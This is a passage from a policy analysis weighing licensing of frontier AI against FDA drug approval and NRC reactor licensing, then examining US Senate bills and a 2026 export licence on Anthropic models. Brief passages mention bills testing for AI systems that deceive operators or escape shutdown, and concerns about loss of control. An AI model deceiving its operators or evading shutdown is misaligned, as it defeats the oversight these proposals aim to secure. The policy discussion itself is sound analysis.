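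The case for clear rules is stronger if the alternative is unpredictable intervention. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how export controls forced Anthropic to suspend public access to two models for 18 days. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. A company can plan for a 45-day review more easily than for an order that arrives after customers have started using its product. But a licensing law would make planning easier only if it also restricted the government's other powers to intervene. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic, it reserved the right to reconsider.

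## Drug and nuclear approval as models

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which civilian power reactors they may build and run. Either agency can keep a product out of use by doing nothing, so their records are the best available guide to how much an AI licence might slow developers. The record on drugs is clearer because economists could compare the supply of new drugs before and after Congress tightened the law in 1962. Reactor projects run late for so many reasons that the delay from licensing is hard to isolate.

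### How a drug reaches the market

A company that has tested a new drug on animals applies to the FDA to test it on people. According to FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the company may begin trials 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that prevents a trial or stops one under way.

Some commenters on these rules wanted holds to take longer to impose. One asked that a hold wait until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where patients' safety was at stake. FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* explains that the procedures have to suit reviewers who have little time to decide, and that a company may change a study significantly once it has begun. An authority that let AI training runs start by default would need a similarly quick way to stop them.

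The Code of Federal Regulations divides human trials into three phases. In Phase 1, researchers look for side effects and a tolerable dose, usually in 20 to 80 people. In Phase 2, they test the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 may involve several thousand patients and provides most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The important trials are controlled, meaning some patients get the drug while similar patients get a placebo or an existing treatment. If researchers assign patients to the groups at random and one group does much better, the drug is the likely reason.

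The company and the FDA agree beforehand on an "end point", the result that will count as success. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of tumour size, which doctors can measure sooner than they can confirm remission. To win approval, the company needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, traditionally from two well-controlled trials, though the FDA can accept one with supporting evidence. It must also show that the drug is safe enough for its purpose, so a cancer drug can be approved with side effects that would rule out a headache pill.

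The FDA aims to decide most standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within ten months, and most priority ones within six. Both periods start 60 days after the company applies. If the agency misses its goal, the company still can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

| Decision | Time limit | If the limit passes without a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start human trials | 30 days | Trials may begin |
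| Sell a new drug, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days | Sales may begin |
| Sell a new drug, now | Usually 10 months, as a goal | The drug stays off the market |
| Build a reactor | 18 months, under a 2025 order | Building remains unlawful |

After the FDA approves a drug, doctors, insurers and companies report suspected harm, and the agency also searches electronic health records for it. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA has much less power at this stage, because a company has the strongest reason to cooperate while it still needs permission to sell.

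### What the 1962 law did to new drugs

Under the 1938 law a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and it could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over human trials and ended approval by default.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced if the law had stayed the same. Using figures for 1948 to 1962, he modeled the number of new drugs as a function of the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and how many drugs already existed. For the following years, the model predicted about 41 wholly new drugs a year, close to the earlier average, but companies introduced only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the 1962 amendments.

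Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman checked whether the quality of new drugs had changed. He used American Medical Association evaluations to identify drugs that might not work, or that seemed no better than a cheaper alternative. These made up 16 of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962, but only 9 of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. That looks like an improvement, though the samples were small and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Peltzman also calculated that wasted spending cancelled out about the same share of the benefit from new drugs in both periods. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the amendments. He estimated that their net cost to consumers was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

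An AI licence that worked like a quota would satisfy someone who mainly wanted fewer frontier models, but would fail someone who wanted safer ones. Peltzman's cost estimate is a poor guide to whether licensing would make models safer, because he left out the amendments' effect on drug safety. He also acknowledged that his method did not suit unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, and the case for licensing AI rests largely on rare disasters. His count of new drugs is more relevant here than his estimate of what they were worth.

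Even that count has a weakness, because Peltzman's model could not separate the law's effects from those of other changes that made drugs harder to develop after 1962. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas listed several such changes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists might have used up the easier discoveries. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Better methods of detecting poisonous effects had also made testing more expensive.

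They used Britain as a comparison because its drug companies faced the same scientific problems and the same shock from thalidomide, but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. They calculated the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending for each country. The table sets the figure for 1966 to 1970 at 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
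| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. After allowing for the British decline, Grabowski and his co-authors estimated that tighter regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They tried to keep the estimate low by assuming that regulation had caused none of the British decline, although Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and its companies also developed drugs for American patients. The comparison still relies heavily on 1960 and 1961, the only years before the American rules tightened for which they had British figures. The law probably did greatly reduce the supply of new drugs, as Peltzman argued, but he was probably wrong to blame it for the whole fall.

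### Where the time went

The FDA's own review slowed from an average of seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to Grabowski and colleagues, who called the data crude. But this was probably the smaller part of the delay. In one version of their model, they assumed that the average time between spending on research and introducing a drug had grown from two and a half years in the early 1950s to eight years in the 1970s. If that is right, the extra 20 months of review accounts for less than a third of the increase, and companies spent the rest developing and testing drugs before they applied.

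Drugs also failed in human trials more often. Grabowski and his co-authors cite estimates that a third of the drugs that entered trials in the 1950s reached the market, compared with fewer than a tenth by the 1970s. Figures for approval time leave out these failures because they cover only approved drugs.

A review that a drug company can tolerate could slow an AI developer drastically. Suppose Corvane, which produces a new model every six months, can't start the next one until the review ends. A seven-month review would cut its pace to 46 per cent of what it was, and a 27-month review would cut it to 18 per cent. During the longer review, an unregulated rival could produce four more models.

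### What fees changed

Congress shortened the wait in 1992 by letting the FDA charge drug companies for reviews. In return, the agency accepted goals for how quickly it would decide. The money paid for more reviewers. The General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that companies withdrew a larger share of drugs for safety reasons after the fees began, although the size of the increase depended on which years it compared.

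In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at 56,000 years. On these figures, the benefit of faster reviews far outweighed the harm.

This history should concern anyone who supports an AI licence because it would be slow. In the first years of the fees, the median wait for drug approval fell by almost half, though the legal standard of proof hardly changed. A later Congress could shorten the wait for AI licences in the same way, by paying for more reviewers. The AI Now Institute warns that the fees also give companies leverage over their own regulator, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them.

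More recent evidence also suggests that the amount of delay is partly a political choice. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more manufacturers entered the generic drug market and prices fell after Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and the FDA eased the barriers to making them. The paper also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. In both cases, products still needed approval before sale.

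### How a reactor gets its licence

Anyone who wants to build a power reactor in the United States needs permission from the NRC, unless the Energy Department or the military authorises the reactor. The older procedure has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of the site. While it builds, it completes the design and applies for an operating licence. This lets work start early, but the company may spend billions of dollars before it knows whether it can run the plant.

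In 1989 the NRC introduced an alternative, a combined licence that covers both building and operation. The NRC can also certify a standard reactor design in advance. A company that uses the design doesn't have to prove it safe again, so the review can concentrate on the site and the company. Before the operator loads fuel, the NRC checks that the finished plant meets the criteria in the licence. An AI authority could copy this by certifying a model once and then reviewing only the uses that other companies make of it.

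The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. This standard allows some risk, and the NRC defines it through detailed technical rules and its own judgement. The agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, though it can weigh costs before demanding anything more. The FDA decides whether a drug's benefits justify its dangers, but the NRC can't excuse inadequate protection on the grounds that a town needs the electricity.

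The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time, at a standard rate of a little over $300 an hour, so a slow review means higher fees as well as lost time. Preparing the application can cost far more than the fees. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design.

### How much of the nuclear delay comes from licensing?

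Two reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia show how hard it is to judge how much licensing delays nuclear power. Their owners applied for combined licences in 2008 and received them in 2012, but construction took more than eleven years, and the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. Two reactors of the same design in South Carolina also received licences in 2012, and their owners abandoned them half-built in 2017. At both sites, the worst delays came after the NRC had issued the licences.

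Regulation may still be partly to blame, because safety rules also affect construction. In the 1970s and early 1980s, particularly after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC changed its requirements while companies were building plants. Some companies had to redesign systems or replace finished work.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks the cost of American plants into components and traces each over five decades to separate the causes of the increase. More than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, the heavy structures around reactors, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase. At recent plants,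 workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to regulation, so the study can't isolate how much licensing added, but its findings make it implausible that licensing explains most of the rise in cost.

Most of these construction problems would not apply to training an AI model, but the problem of changing requirements could. If officials added to the list of requirements in *Certified Safe* near the end of a training run, the developer might have to repeat months of work, much as reactor builders did.

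### The attempt to speed up reactors

Congress and the White House have both tried to make the NRC license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, cut hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors and told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. For some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, it set a 25-month limit for a combined licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to adopt rules requiring a decision on any new reactor within 18 months. If the agency misses the deadline, the order limits the fees it can collect but does not grant the licence by default.

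Early reviews under this pressure have been quicker. In December 2025 the NRC's staff completed their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the 27 they had originally planned. The application was for a construction permit, so the company would still need an operating licence. In May 2025 the agency also approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor in less than two years, whereas the technical review of the first version had taken about three and a half. The second review was bound to be easier because the staff already knew the basic design.

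These reviews show that the NRC can decide faster. It will take years to find out whether the plants produce electricity any sooner, and longer to learn whether the reviewers missed something.

### Do the comparisons work for AI?

The AI Now Institute convened former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and other experts to ask whether AI needs its own FDA. Its report takes no position on a new agency. It argues that FDA-style approval suits specific applications of AI better than the general-purpose models underneath, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with those models. For general-purpose models, it suggests looking at financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, and requiring developers to document how they built the model and what data they used. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more ambitious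 and draws lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models themselves.

The AI Now report's objection is strong if an authority has to certify that a model is safe for every use. It is weaker if the authority only has to rule out a few severe dangers, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, because reviewers can test for those without knowing every way the model will be used.

The AI Now report describes a drug as a fixed object. The pill a patient takes is chemically the same as the one in the trial, so the trial remains informative for years. A model can become more capable after its review even if its weights stay the same, and developers replace their models far more often than drug companies change a molecule. Reactors are the better comparison in this respect, because operators modify them and need the NRC's approval for changes that significantly affect safety.

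Researchers could answer some questions about AI with controlled trials like those for drugs. For example, they could give a model to half of a group of novices and see whether that half did better at a laboratory task than the rest. But no trial can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe, because even one would be unacceptable. Nuclear engineers have the same problem, so they calculate the risk by estimating how likely each pump or valve is to fail and working out which combinations of failures would damage the reactor. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model, and people disagree about whether developers can make a convincing safety case without them.

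A drug company says what its drug is for, and the FDA can check whether it works. The AI Now Institute points out that companies with general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. It wants developers to prove benefits as well as safety, since officials can't judge whether a risk is worth taking unless they know what the public gets in return. That is reasonable in principle, but adding proof of effectiveness, a central demand of the 1962 drug amendments, to an AI licence would probably make licensing much slower.

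In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poison used in antifreeze, killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Officials could not recover published weights this way, because anyone who downloads them can copy them, but a developer can withdraw a paid online service more easily than any drug. A licensing authority would therefore have good reason to demand much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it sells access online.

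The federal government built reactors before it licensed private ones, so it already had considerable expertise when it began regulating them, whereas the most advanced knowledge of AI is inside the companies. The FDA's history is more encouraging because it began from a similar position. The early drug industry was also secretive, and officials knew little about how its products worked. The AI Now report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that companies produced much of what we know about drugs because they needed it to win approval. An AI licence could have a similar effect if the licensing authority published enough of what it learned.

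### Where the trust came from

The FDA's best-known success is its refusal to approve thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, kept asking the company for more data, and meanwhile doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. The United States escaped most of the harm, though the company had already given the drug to some American doctors for experimental use. As Peltzman notes, the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The agency won much of its reputation before Congress adopted the rules that economists blame for the fall in new drugs.

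The later rules did more than add delay. When Kelsey was reviewing, a drug was approved by default if the reviewer did not act before the deadline, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the time run out. Ending approval by default removed that danger, but it also meant that reviews could go on indefinitely.

Doctors and insurers also made drug approval credible. The AI Now Institute calls them a second line of defence, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug even after the FDA has approved it. A 2007 law helped too, by requiring the FDA to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, which lets outside experts look for mistakes. AI has few equivalent checks. Most people can start using a new model without asking a professional whether it suits them, and the person an AI system affects is often not the one who chose it, as when a bank uses a model to assess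 a customer's loan.

The record of drug approval suggests that Congress could remove some delay from an AI licence without making approval less trustworthy. More reviewers would shorten the queue, and settled requirements would spare developers from repeating work. Cutting the time companies spend on trials could make approval less trustworthy, because doctors rely on it largely for the evidence those trials provide. If developers had to produce evidence of similar quality for each frontier model, most of the slowdown would come before they applied, and a faster agency could do little to shorten it.

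## Licensing and testing bills in the US Senate

Two groups of senators have proposed licences for advanced AI, one in 2023 and one in 2024, but only in outlines, not in bills. Senators have since moved away from licensing, though they have kept proposing rules for the most capable models. Their later bills would make developers test their models, report the results or give the government access before release. Only one of these bills clearly lets officials refuse a release, and it does not make the developer wait for their decision.

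### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office published, covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A small firm that sold face-matching software to police forces would therefore probably need a licence too.

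A company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence. The licence would cover the developer. A company that held one and maintained these programmes would not need permission under the framework for each new model.

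The framework uses "register" and "license" for what seems to be the same duty. It does not specify what a company is forbidden to do without a license, which is the first thing a licensing law has to settle. It also sets no deadline for decisions and does not specify the size of fines. Enforcement would come from the oversight body, private lawsuits, and possibly state attorneys general.

Blumenthal and Hawley were mostly concerned with harms that had already begun, including sexual deepfakes, election interference and breaches of privacy. This leaves their framework open to an objection from people who otherwise favour licensing. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, thought a licence could well be excessive for the models of 2023, which included GPT-4. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill on advanced AI two years later, it proposed a testing programme instead of a licence.

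### From a licence to a power to prohibit

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower framework on 16 April 2024. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. King's office described it as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from future models (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024).

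AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, lists the text as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. Developers would notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before deploying it. The word "licence" fits here because the developer needs an authority's permission for a particular act.

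The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the framework but wanted it to cover loss of control as well as misuse. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI argued that an autonomous system could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill but dropped the licence. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or built for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. The models must also be accessible to users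 in the United States. This condition fits badly with the bill's security and testing standards for the training period, when outside users normally have no access.

Anyone who wants to deploy a covered model must first evaluate it with a test that the office has designed, submit the results and give written notice. The test measures how much the model adds to what a person could do towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. The under secretary who heads the office may then open a review, which must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce a risk to national security, the under secretary may prohibit deployment.

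The under secretary can prohibit a model, but no clause bars its release during the review. The ban applies only to models already prohibited, so Corvane could apparently give notice one day and release its model the next. If it published the weights, an order three months later would achieve little. The Secretary of Commerce could close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary set timelines for these duties. A rule requiring notice 90 days before release would make the developer wait for the review, though it could still release the model if the 90 days passed without an order.

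Developers that gave no notice would be harder to stop. The under secretary can prohibit a model only after a review, and the first review starts from the developer's notice. A company that did not give notice would risk fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could go to court to enforce the law. But the bill's prison sentence of up to ten years applies only to people who knowingly deploy a model that the office has already prohibited.

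A company that did wait could be delayed by more than six months, not counting any time it spent repairing the model. A refusal could take 95 days, including five for the office to announce its decision, and a second review could take another 95. An appeal to the Secretary could add 90 days.

Like the framework, the bill also covered hardware. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to check the identity of foreign customers, and owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have to report the centres' locations. At its theoretical maximum speed, a data centre of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The reports would help officials find sites capable of training a covered model, but the bill dropped the framework's requirement to notify officials before a training run.

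In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Hassan's office said the bill aimed to protect national security from threats that future models might pose. The bill's opening sections add that American industry should keep its advantage over foreign adversaries and that new rules should not keep out new companies. Those aims may explain why the senators settled for a review that officials could choose not to open. They did not adopt MIRI's suggestion. The bill forbids the reviewing office to require this evaluation for risks other than chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber ones, so officials could use it to test whether a model can write an attack on a power station but not whether it obeys its operators.

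AGORA's entry for the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct. The senators introduced it on 19 December, about two weeks before the end of that Congress, when unpassed bills lapse.

### Does S. 2938 require approval?

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would bar anyone from deploying an AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they comply with the bill's requirements. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. On a quick reading, the bill looks like a licensing law. Legisletter, a site that tracks legislation, describes it in a summary titled *S. 2938* as creating a mandatory federal review system.

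S. 2938 requires developers to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and, on request, to give the Secretary of Energy the materials the programme needs, which may include code, training data and weights. The department has to give each participant a report on the risks it found, and it would develop recommendations for containing them. The bill sets no pass mark, and the Secretary cannot stop a release because of a bad result, so a developer could lawfully sell a model the day after receiving an alarming report.

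The bill does not define when a developer has participated enough. It sets no deadline for the tests or the report and provides for no certificate. If Corvane handed over its weights and released the model on 1 June, and the department did not report until 1 October, Corvane could argue that it had been participating all along. The wording favours that argument, since the programme's job is to "offer" testing, but if a court disagreed, the 122 days would cost Corvane at least $122 million. A careful company would probably ask for written confirmation that it had complied, and the department could then delay the release by replying slowly. A sentence defining participation would remove the problem.

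The duty to hand over materials under S. 2938 could also apply well before release, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask for training data during the run. This goes further than S. 5616, which concentrates its review on the weeks around deployment. But S. 2938 covers only developers of systems intended for interstate or foreign commerce, and a laboratory could argue that the bill doesn't cover a model it never planned to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

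Loss of control, which MIRI had found missing in 2024, is central to S. 2938. The bill's tests would check for "adverse AI incidents", including attempts to deceive operators or escape shutdown. But the bill also defines loss of control to include any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, so a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 would count. This broad definition does little harm while the test results serve only as information. If Congress later required models to show no loss of control under the same definition, no existing model would pass.

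Hawley and Blumenthal say S. 2938 is meant to give Congress evidence before it decides on permanent rules. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill could therefore lead to licensing, but only if Congress passed another law. Congress would also have to approve any change to the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the department could not adjust it quickly as training methods improved.

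Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, noted that the bill gives the department no new money and no power to regulate developers. The post still called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosures and penalty, and predicted that it would certainly grow into active regulation. That is too certain, since Congress would have to vote again. The prediction is reasonable about pressure on developers, who would find it awkward to release a model after a damning federal report, at least if the report leaked.

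Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter listed no further action by June 2026. A broader AI bill drafted by Senator Blackburn's office has a part whose section headings repeat those of S. 2938, including the headings for the obligation to participate and the evaluation programme.

### Warner's 21 days and the "voluntary" guidance

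Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) requires that the National Security Agency get 21 days of access to the most advanced models and that the models be entered in a public registry, but it doesn't require the agency to test every model it receives. The bill therefore requires less testing than Warner's office suggested in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), which described a "mandatory secure testing environment" for these models.

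The agency would run a test-bed, a secure set of computers where operators of critical infrastructure could see how an unreleased model affects their systems. An electricity company might learn that the model can break into its control software, and the company could then fix the flaw before anyone else could use the model to find it. This work takes time, and the bill gives the agency and the infrastructure companies three weeks. It doesn't require the agency to have the power to refuse a release.

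The penalty makes it unclear whether the bill also requires approval. Whoever violates the access rule must pay at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the agency issues after testing. Fining someone for not having the guidance suggests that it is required, even though the bill calls it voluntary.

Lawyers could read the clause in two ways. On a narrow reading, only a company that has broken the access rule is fined, and the guidance just determines when the fine stops growing. On a broad reading, no company may sell a covered model until it has the guidance, so the agency could keep a model off the market by withholding the guidance. The broad reading would make S. 5061 a form of prior approval with no deadline.

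The table shows the minimum fine if Corvane leaves its model on sale and the guidance arrives 60 days after release.

| When Corvane gives access | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days before release | Nothing | $6 million |
| 14 days before release | $6 million | $6 million |

The narrow reading is much stronger. The fine is for people who violate the access rule, which covers only access, and a company can fix a violation without the guidance. The agency's advice is also meant to inform "voluntary vendor actions", and a requirement for selling a product would not normally be called voluntary.

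The reference to guidance may be a drafting mistake. The text on the U.S. Senate website has several others. It cites the wrong subsection for the test-bed, and it has the Attorney General "commending" an enforcement action, where the word must be "commencing". Even so, a company that gave access late would keep being fined until the agency issued guidance, which it has no deadline to do. Ending the fine on a fixed date after the agency gets access would solve this. By contrast, the bill sets no specific fine for failing to join the registry.

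Warner argued that the country can both lead in AI and have sensible rules, and that its leadership depends on getting the rules right. People who want tougher regulation have a fair objection to his approach. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations called for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

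S. 5061 would not meet those demands, because its best practices and guidance are not binding and its access rule applies at release. S. 2938 would make testing compulsory but would not set a standard that models must meet. S. 5616 had binding standards, but developers would have evaluated their own models and could have used them internally without permission. The letter did not explicitly call for a licence, but if a model had to meet a binding standard before release, someone would have to decide whether it had done so.

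According to the July 2026 version of PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5061 (119th)*, Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee, where it remained.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

Warner's later bill with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would set up an AI Safety Board and require access to a model 45 days before release. PYMNTS linked the bill to AI executives' warnings about rogue agents and to growing anxiety among voters.

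A 45-day right of access is only a notice period. It is less clear whether the board could also refuse to allow a release, so it would be unwise to call the bill a licensing bill. If it requires only access, it would delay each release by about 15 days for a developer that already spends 30 days on its own safety tests, while S. 5061 would not delay that developer at all.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner would keep pressing for it, though he expected Congress to stay away until after the 3 November election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate talks involving Cruz,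 John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had also stalled by then.

A single senator's objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. Senators sometimes request unanimous consent when they expect to fail, because an opponent then has to object in public. But Cruz's opposition mattered more than most, because he chaired the Commerce Committee, where both S. 2938 and S. 5061 had been sent.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, made a fuller argument against such bills on 16 September, when he blocked a different one, the AI Emergency Button Act. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried to pass his bill in the same way. It would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch controlled by the company rather than the government. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand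 the technology before imposing broad requirements, and worried that an open-ended rule could affect search engines or the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study could mean more delay.

Paul's worry about breadth applies well to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which could cover many ordinary products. It applies less to bills with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which would leave most medical software alone unless its makers trained a very large model themselves. His point about understanding the technology first could even support S. 2938, which would collect evidence and leave the decision on licensing for later.

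### The Senate from January 2027

The election gave Democrats 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau and colleagues. On 1 December the Democratic senators re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not taken a position on one. An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters considered AI and data centres important in choosing a candidate. That gives senators a reason to act, but it is poor evidence of support for licensing, since the figure includes voters who object to data centres' electricity use.

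Democrats will control the committees and the timetable, so Cruz will no longer be able to keep a bill in the Commerce Committee. But a single senator can still block a request for unanimous consent, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. President Trump could veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate.

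On those numbers, S. 2938 has some advantage over Warner's two bills, because Hawley is a Republican and only Democrats introduced the others. Any of these bills that has not become law will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it, and could change its terms. To turn S. 2938 into a licensing law, they would need to add a standard that models must meet, a power to refuse models that don't meet it, and a requirement that developers wait for the decision. The waiting requirement would slow development the most, but S. 5616 includes the other two without it.

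| Proposal | Who or what it covers | What must happen, and before which act | Can officials refuse? | Deadline | Penalty | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Registration and a licence; the licensed act is not specified | Implied | None | Amount not specified | Remained an outline |
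| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, April 2024 | Frontier developers and large-scale computing | Notice before training; evaluation and a licence for deployment | Yes, by withholding the licence | Unclear | Unclear | Became S. 5616, without the licence |
| S. 5616, December 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields | Developer's own evaluation and notice before release | Yes, after a review | 90 days for the review, but release need not wait | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | Lapsed in January 2025 |
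| S. 2938, September 2025 | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Participation in federal testing, and materials on request, before release | No | None for the tests | At least $1 million a day | In committee in June 2026 |
| S. 5061, July 2026 | Models that perform, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on seriously risky tasks | Access for the National Security Agency, and registration, before release | No express power | Access 21 days ahead | At least $100,000 a day | In committee in July 2026 |
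| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, 2026 | Unclear | Access before release | Unclear | Access 45 days ahead | Unclear | Cruz blocked unanimous consent on 29 September 2026 |

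## The export licence imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two AI models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

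At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, to whom the licence requirement did not apply.

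Two weeks of talks followed, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as daily and intense. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the requirement on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

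### How export law reached a chatbot

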